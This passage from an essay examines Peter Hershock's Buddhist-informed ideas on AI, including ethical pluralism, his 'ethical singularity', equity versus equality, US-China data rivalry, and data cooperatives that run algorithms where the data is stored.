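The group that designed the bear was lucky, because each objection led to a better idea. Suppose instead that the Buddhist concludes that no child should have an AI companion, the liberal concludes that parents should decide, and neither changes their mind after a year of respectful discussion. The company still has to choose whether to sell the bear. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists aggregation, the combining of conflicting preferences, among the field's persistent challenges, so engineers have no settled answer either.

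Hershock comes closest to answering this at the end of the 2022 conversation, when Richard asks what comes next. He says it "will have to be improvised" by people who recognize the value of all perspectives and resist making any single one universal. He might add that a voting rule would treat a predicament as a problem. But if the traditions have no procedure for deciding, the company will decide for them.

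His reply is also harder for some traditions to accept than for others. Many Christians, Muslims and followers of Kant believe that their central moral claims hold for everyone. They can learn from outsiders, but they would have to give up part of their own perspective to agree that nobody should make a single perspective universal.

People with opposed values have sometimes agreed on rules without agreeing on reasons. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that, in discussions before the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, people from opposed ideologies agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why. The Buddhist and the liberal could likewise agree that no toy may tell a child to hide abuse. Hershock opposes a common global ethics, but an ethical ecosystem could include a few rules that many traditions support for their own reasons and still leave those traditions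 free to differ about nearly everything else.

### Is mutual contribution a Buddhist standard?

Members of an ethical ecosystem need a way to tell whether a tradition is helping. Hershock's standard, which he bases on the Buddhist teaching of interdependence, is mutual contribution to shared flourishing. A critic could say that he rejects a single global ethics and then uses a Buddhist standard to judge all other traditions.

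In the Harvard talk, Hershock says "this is not Buddhism" of the virtues he recommends, because people all over the world value patience and mastery of attention. In the 2020 paper, he presents the bodhisattva, who vows to free all beings from suffering, as one ideal beside liberal, communitarian, Confucian, Islamic and indigenous ones. In these replies, he defends the virtues and ideals that each tradition might bring, but not the standard for judging contributions. He also writes in the 2020 paper that people should affirm interdependence, and not independence, as morally and metaphysically basic, and many liberals would refuse to join on those terms.

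The standard has wider appeal than the argument for it. Catholics speak of the common good, and many southern African philosophers speak of *ubuntu*, the idea that a person is a person through other people. Still, the standard is not neutral. Someone who follows Kant may think a promise binds even when breaking it would help everybody flourish, and a devout Muslim may put obedience to God first. Both could accept mutual contribution as a working rule for designing a toy bear, but not as the final test of their ethics.

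### The ethical singularity

Hershock thinks people have little time to build such an ecosystem, because they are approaching what he calls an ethical singularity. He adapts the term from the "technological singularity", a hypothetical moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and may start to act in its own interest. In mathematics, a function can become infinite at a singularity, so Hershock first defines his as the time when evaluating value systems becomes infinitely important. Later in the Harvard talk, he compares it to a black hole, where people can no more change their karma than light can escape. The first definition gives people a reason to start work, but under the second, work would be useless once the singularity arrived. By 2022, he had settled on the second.

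In the talk, people reach this point because AI keeps feeding their present desires back to them. The trials of recommendation systems show a much weaker influence. The Buddhism & AI Initiative suggests a more plausible route, in which people hand over more and more decisions at work, in government and in war to AI systems. People could still change their minds, but doing so would have less effect on what happened.

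In 2020, Hershock expected the ethical singularity in perhaps 10 or 20 years. He said superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, might be 50, 200 or 1,000 years away. He therefore called preparing for superintelligence prudent, but described the effort to align AI with human values as a good response to the wrong concern.

Forecasters now expect very capable AI much sooner than the 200 or 1,000 years Hershock mentioned. In 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human experts at almost everything around the end of 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil expects it to take longer, but decades at most.

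Hershock can therefore no longer assume that the ethical singularity will come first. His account of the alignment predicament does not depend on when powerful AI arrives, since the landlord and the tenants will want different things regardless. But his remedy does, because traditions often take generations to learn from one another, and if the shorter forecasts are right, they have only a few years.

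Hershock has since changed how he ranks the dangers. In the abstract of a later conference talk, *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity?*, on American University's website, he calls the existential risks of artificial superintelligence "undeniable", though he gives no new date. His remedy has changed less, because he still calls for "improvisational labor", now to align AI with human freedom of intention. In the interview with AI & Faith, he says that seeing how fast people were adopting digital technology during six months in China convinced him of the need to "put the brakes on". The shorter forecasts strengthen the case for slowing down, because an ethical ecosystem would take time to grow.

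## Equity and the control of data

Hershock's most practical proposal for AI concerns who keeps data and who decides how companies and governments use it. He hopes the proposal would increase equity as well as diversity, but by "equity" he doesn't mean equal shares or equal opportunities.

### Equity without equality

Hershock (2012) titled the eighth chapter of *Valuing Diversity* "Delinking Equity and Equality", and he explains in the 2010 article why he separates the two. He calls universal equality a fiction because two people can be equal in some respect, such as citizenship, but never as whole people with their own histories and relationships. He grants that this fiction helped establish human rights and widened access to universities, but he worries that institutions that guarantee equality may overlook the differences through which people could contribute to one another.

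In the same article, he describes equity as "a function of differences being brought into fair and apt coordination", which happens when people are clear about and committed to shared flourishing. He adds that equity is evident in "strengths for acting in our own self-interest, in ways deemed valuable by others". By strength he means the capacity to relate freely and contribute, whereas power is the ability to determine what happens. In Richard and Hershock, he describes pursuing equity as a "limitlessly progressive endeavor" to improve the quality of people's inclusion.

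Suppose a deaf student joins a seminar. If the university treats her exactly like everyone else, she can't hear the lecture. To give her an equal opportunity, it pays for an interpreter. Equity in Hershock's sense would also change the class. The students might learn to speak one at a time, which helps those still learning English, and she might change their minds about whether thought depends on speech.

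This is why Hershock says there can be no lasting equity without diversity. An interpreter gets the student into the discussion, but the quality of her inclusion depends on what she and her classmates do for one another. He had already paired equity with diversity in *Relating freely* (Hershock, 2008), where he connected global poverty with failing schools and hoped that education could help people achieve more of both together.

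In a footnote to the 2010 article, Hershock says he isn't justifying gaps in wealth, though someone could use this idea to do so by saying that the poor merely contribute differently. He wants to redress historical wrongs as well as protect equal rights. In the introduction to *Valuing Diversity*, he reports with concern that the richest 2 percent of people held half the world's wealth, while the poorest half held less than 1 percent. The 2015 essay gives a Buddhist reason to look at history, which is that people can resolve their troubles only by seeing things as they have come to be. In the seminar, that history would include the many years in which schools for deaf children banned sign language.

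A defender of equality could still reply that equality never required people to be the same. The claim that a professor and a man with advanced dementia have equal rights is about how others should treat them. The man may no longer be able to act in ways that others value, so Hershock's definition gives him a weak claim to care, while equal rights give him a strong one. Hershock can avoid this difficulty by keeping equal rights as a minimum and using equity to ask what people could achieve beyond that minimum.

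### A test for technology

In an interview on The Good Robot podcast, Hershock says that good technology must enhance diversity and produce equity. He applies this test to technologies, which he distinguishes from tools. A tool is something a person can pick up, use and put down, and can be judged by how well it does its job. A technology is a system of practices. Communications technology includes phones, mines, cell towers, laws and people's expectations about how fast a friend should reply.

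The distinction matters because people can give up a tool much more easily than a technology. A mother can throw away her phone, but she will still live in a town where the school announces closures through an app. A phone may also work perfectly even if the system around it makes neighbors less useful to one another.

### Checkmate and stalemate

Hershock applies the test to the competition between the United States and China over AI and the rules for data. In *Beyond Digital Competition*, he compares the likely outcomes to checkmate, in which one country's system governs the world's data, and stalemate, in which each country or bloc has its own system.

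Hershock opposes a single system because it would lock in one set of values, although it would stop companies from escaping oversight by moving between jurisdictions. A machine-learning system can get better at pursuing the objective engineers give it but can't choose a different one. As people adapt to the system, their behavior produces data that makes the objective look right. He expects an American victory in the AI race to spread populism, militarism and market individualism, and a Chinese victory to spread harmony engineered by the Communist Party. He attributes both results to what each country would have to do to win, not to essential flaws in either way of life.

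Stalemate would repeat the lock-in on a smaller scale and give the world variety without diversity. Hershock adds that separated countries would find it harder to deliberate about shared predicaments such as climate change. They would also lose some of the benefits of AI. If each country kept its health data to itself, for example, researchers would be slower to track a new disease like Covid-19.

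Lawmakers sometimes learn from one another even when their countries keep separate data systems. China's 2021 privacy law borrowed heavily from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, although China and the EU disagree about a great deal. The borrowing had limits, since the Chinese government kept broad access to its citizens' data.

Hershock's alternative is "governance diversity", in which countries keep different systems that benefit one another. One obstacle is what Wang (2025), in *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics*, calls an emerging digital security dilemma between the United States and China. In a security dilemma, each side takes precautions that the other sees as threats. If Washington blocks a Chinese app to protect Americans' data, Beijing may see a reason to block American software, and each government then has more evidence that its fears were justified.

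### Sending the algorithm to the data

Hershock wants to change the competition by taking control of data away from both companies and states. He borrows the main institution, the data cooperative, from Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT. The plan has five steps:

1. Each person has a right to keep the data she generates, much as she has a right to control her own body.
2. She deposits it in a cooperative of her choice, anywhere in the world, and can withdraw it later.
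3. The members vote on which uses to allow. They might accept medical research and refuse military targeting.
4. A company or government that wants to use the data submits its algorithm, and the cooperative checks it. Hershock calls this "algorithm passport control".
5. The algorithm runs where the data is stored. The encrypted records stay put, and only combined results leave.

Suppose three cooperatives for people with asthma have 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 members (the cooperatives and numbers are invented). A researcher wants to know what share of them had an attack during a week of wildfire smoke. Her program visits each cooperative and brings back rates of 4, 6 and 5 percent, which she combines as follows:

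$$\bar{r} = \frac{\sum_k n_k r_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of members in cooperative $k$, and $r_k$ is its rate. The result is (80 + 180 + 250) / 10,000, or 5.1 percent, the same rate she would have found by copying every record into one file. If the largest cooperative votes no, she gets 5.2 percent from the other two.

Combined results can still reveal information about individuals. If the smallest cooperative reports 80 attacks, then admits one new member and reports 81 for the same week, anyone who knows who joined learns something about her health. To prevent this, the cooperative would have to refuse some questions or add a little random error to its answers.

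Hershock hopes these rights would move the competition inside each country. The American and Chinese governments would each have to persuade their own citizens that the government's algorithms served them. But both governments would first have to give up power. An August 2025 article in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, pointed out that states still have significant control over data, computing resources and algorithms. Hershock concedes that his plan may be naive.

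### Why data is not like oil

Hershock objects to the common claim that data is the new oil, because oil is scarce and burning it uses it up, whereas any number of people can use the same data without reducing it. He also rejects a comparison with water, which people can reuse but can also run short of or pollute. Using data usually creates more of it, as when the asthma researcher's results become data for a study of air filters.

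Hershock calls the world's data a "relational commons". An ordinary commons, such as a village pasture, needs limits because too many sheep will ruin it. He thinks a relational commons becomes richer as more people draw on it, because they find new connections among things that mattered enough for someone to record. He therefore wants everyone to have access to it, through algorithms that visit the data.

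Data can harm people even though it can't be used up. Suppose the asthma study finds that attacks are common in one neighborhood, and an insurer raises its prices there. Some of the people who pay more never joined a cooperative or voted. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council describes data as "more about groups than individuals", and the insurer's price increase is a good example.

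The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that data connects people who share features, so democratic institutions should govern it on behalf of everyone affected. This conclusion fits Hershock's philosophy better than his own plan does. He wants to abandon the liberal idea of the individual, yet his plan starts from each individual's rights over her own data. Voting within a cooperative makes the plan less individualistic, but people outside the cooperative who are affected by the data would need a vote too.

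### What exists so far

Parts of the plan already exist. The European Union's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, recognizes data cooperatives as one kind of intermediary between people and those who want their data. Europeans also have a right to take much of their data from one service to another, but the first company can often keep a copy, so this falls short of the right Hershock wants.

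MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store health data and decide for each study whether researchers may use it. This gives each person more control than Hershock's plan, in which a majority could approve a use that some members dislike. Data cooperatives remain far smaller than the credit unions Hershock compares them to, which have more than 140 million members in the United States alone.

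The technical part of the plan has worked on a much larger scale without cooperatives. In 2020, researchers in England built OpenSAFELY, a system that runs their programs on patients' records where the records are already stored. They used it to study about 17 million adults and nearly 11,000 deaths linked to Covid-19, and found a higher risk of death among people in poor areas and among Black and South Asian people. The patients did not vote on the study, so sending algorithms to the data can work at the scale of a country without giving people a say.

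A data cooperative also needs income. A credit union earns interest on loans, but a data cooperative has to charge its members, find grants or sell access to their data. Meta took in about $165 billion in 2024 and had more than three billion daily users, or roughly $50 per user. Most of that revenue is not payment for data alone, so suppose a cooperative could earn $5 per member a year. With 10,000 members, it would have $50,000 a year, too little to hire one good security engineer. It would also have a reason to approve algorithms whose owners pay well, and poor members might feel they had to vote for approval because they needed the money.

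A thousand such cooperatives would not amount to diversity if each only guarded its own records. They would come closer if the asthma cooperative found an early sign of dangerous smoke, a farm workers' cooperative used it to decide when to stop work, and the farm workers' records then improved the warning. Hershock's plan permits this kind of exchange, but none of its three rights makes it likely. Equity would depend on whether farm workers could also choose research questions, rather than only supply data for other people's studies.

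### What members could ask of an algorithm

Cooperatives would need a way to decide which algorithms to admit, and Hershock's 2025 requirements for AI could help. Hershock wants AI to support intelligent human practices, and he objects to services that start by supplementing those practices and end up replacing them. He also wants AI to foster concentration, to promote freedom of attention and intention, and to create settings where people work to get better at valuing and contributing to what they share. The first requirement develops a concern from Hershock (2021), who asked how people could resist "smart services" that displace intelligent human practices.

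A cooperative of language learners could put all this into a contract. It might accept an AI tutor that gives hints and lets students try again, but refuse one that writes their sentences for them and interrupts them with warnings about losing a streak. Members would have to allow exceptions, such as for a refugee who needs a translation to complete a housing form by five o'clock and has no time for a lesson.

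The requirement to support human skills depends on who would otherwise do the work. In *Is the AI Future Here?*, Hershock describes an AI agent he saw at a 2025 forum in Hong Kong, which chatted with guests and arranged meetings between them. He found it impressive and depressing, because it seemed to replace a human skill. But he also reports that more than 40 percent of people in East Asia may be over 60 by the middle of the century. A robot that lifts an old man out of bed replaces nobody if no nurse is available, and it may leave his daughter with more energy to talk to him.

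### Data without computing power

Members of a data cooperative can set conditions only if companies need their data. If 10,000 people leave a service with 100 million users, the company loses 0.01% of its users' records and will hardly notice. People with a rare disease have more leverage, because a single cooperative might hold most of the existing records. Most people have little leverage over the developers of large language models, who have already trained them on enormous amounts of public text. A new right to keep one's data would not remove what a finished model has learned.

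The plan also assumes that the algorithm can be moved to where the data is kept. A program that counts asthma attacks will run on a laptop, but the largest AI models need racks of specialized chips, and their developers don't want to give copies to outsiders. A cooperative could rent computers and run an open model, one that anybody can download. To use the most capable closed models, its members would usually have to send their data to the developer, unless the developer agreed to install the model somewhere the members trusted.

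Governments have begun to control where models can go. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the US government asks developers for early access to top models under a voluntary framework. In June, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not their use through websites and apps. Under those rules, a cooperative in Canada could send its members' data to a restricted model in China more easily than it could run the model where the data is kept.
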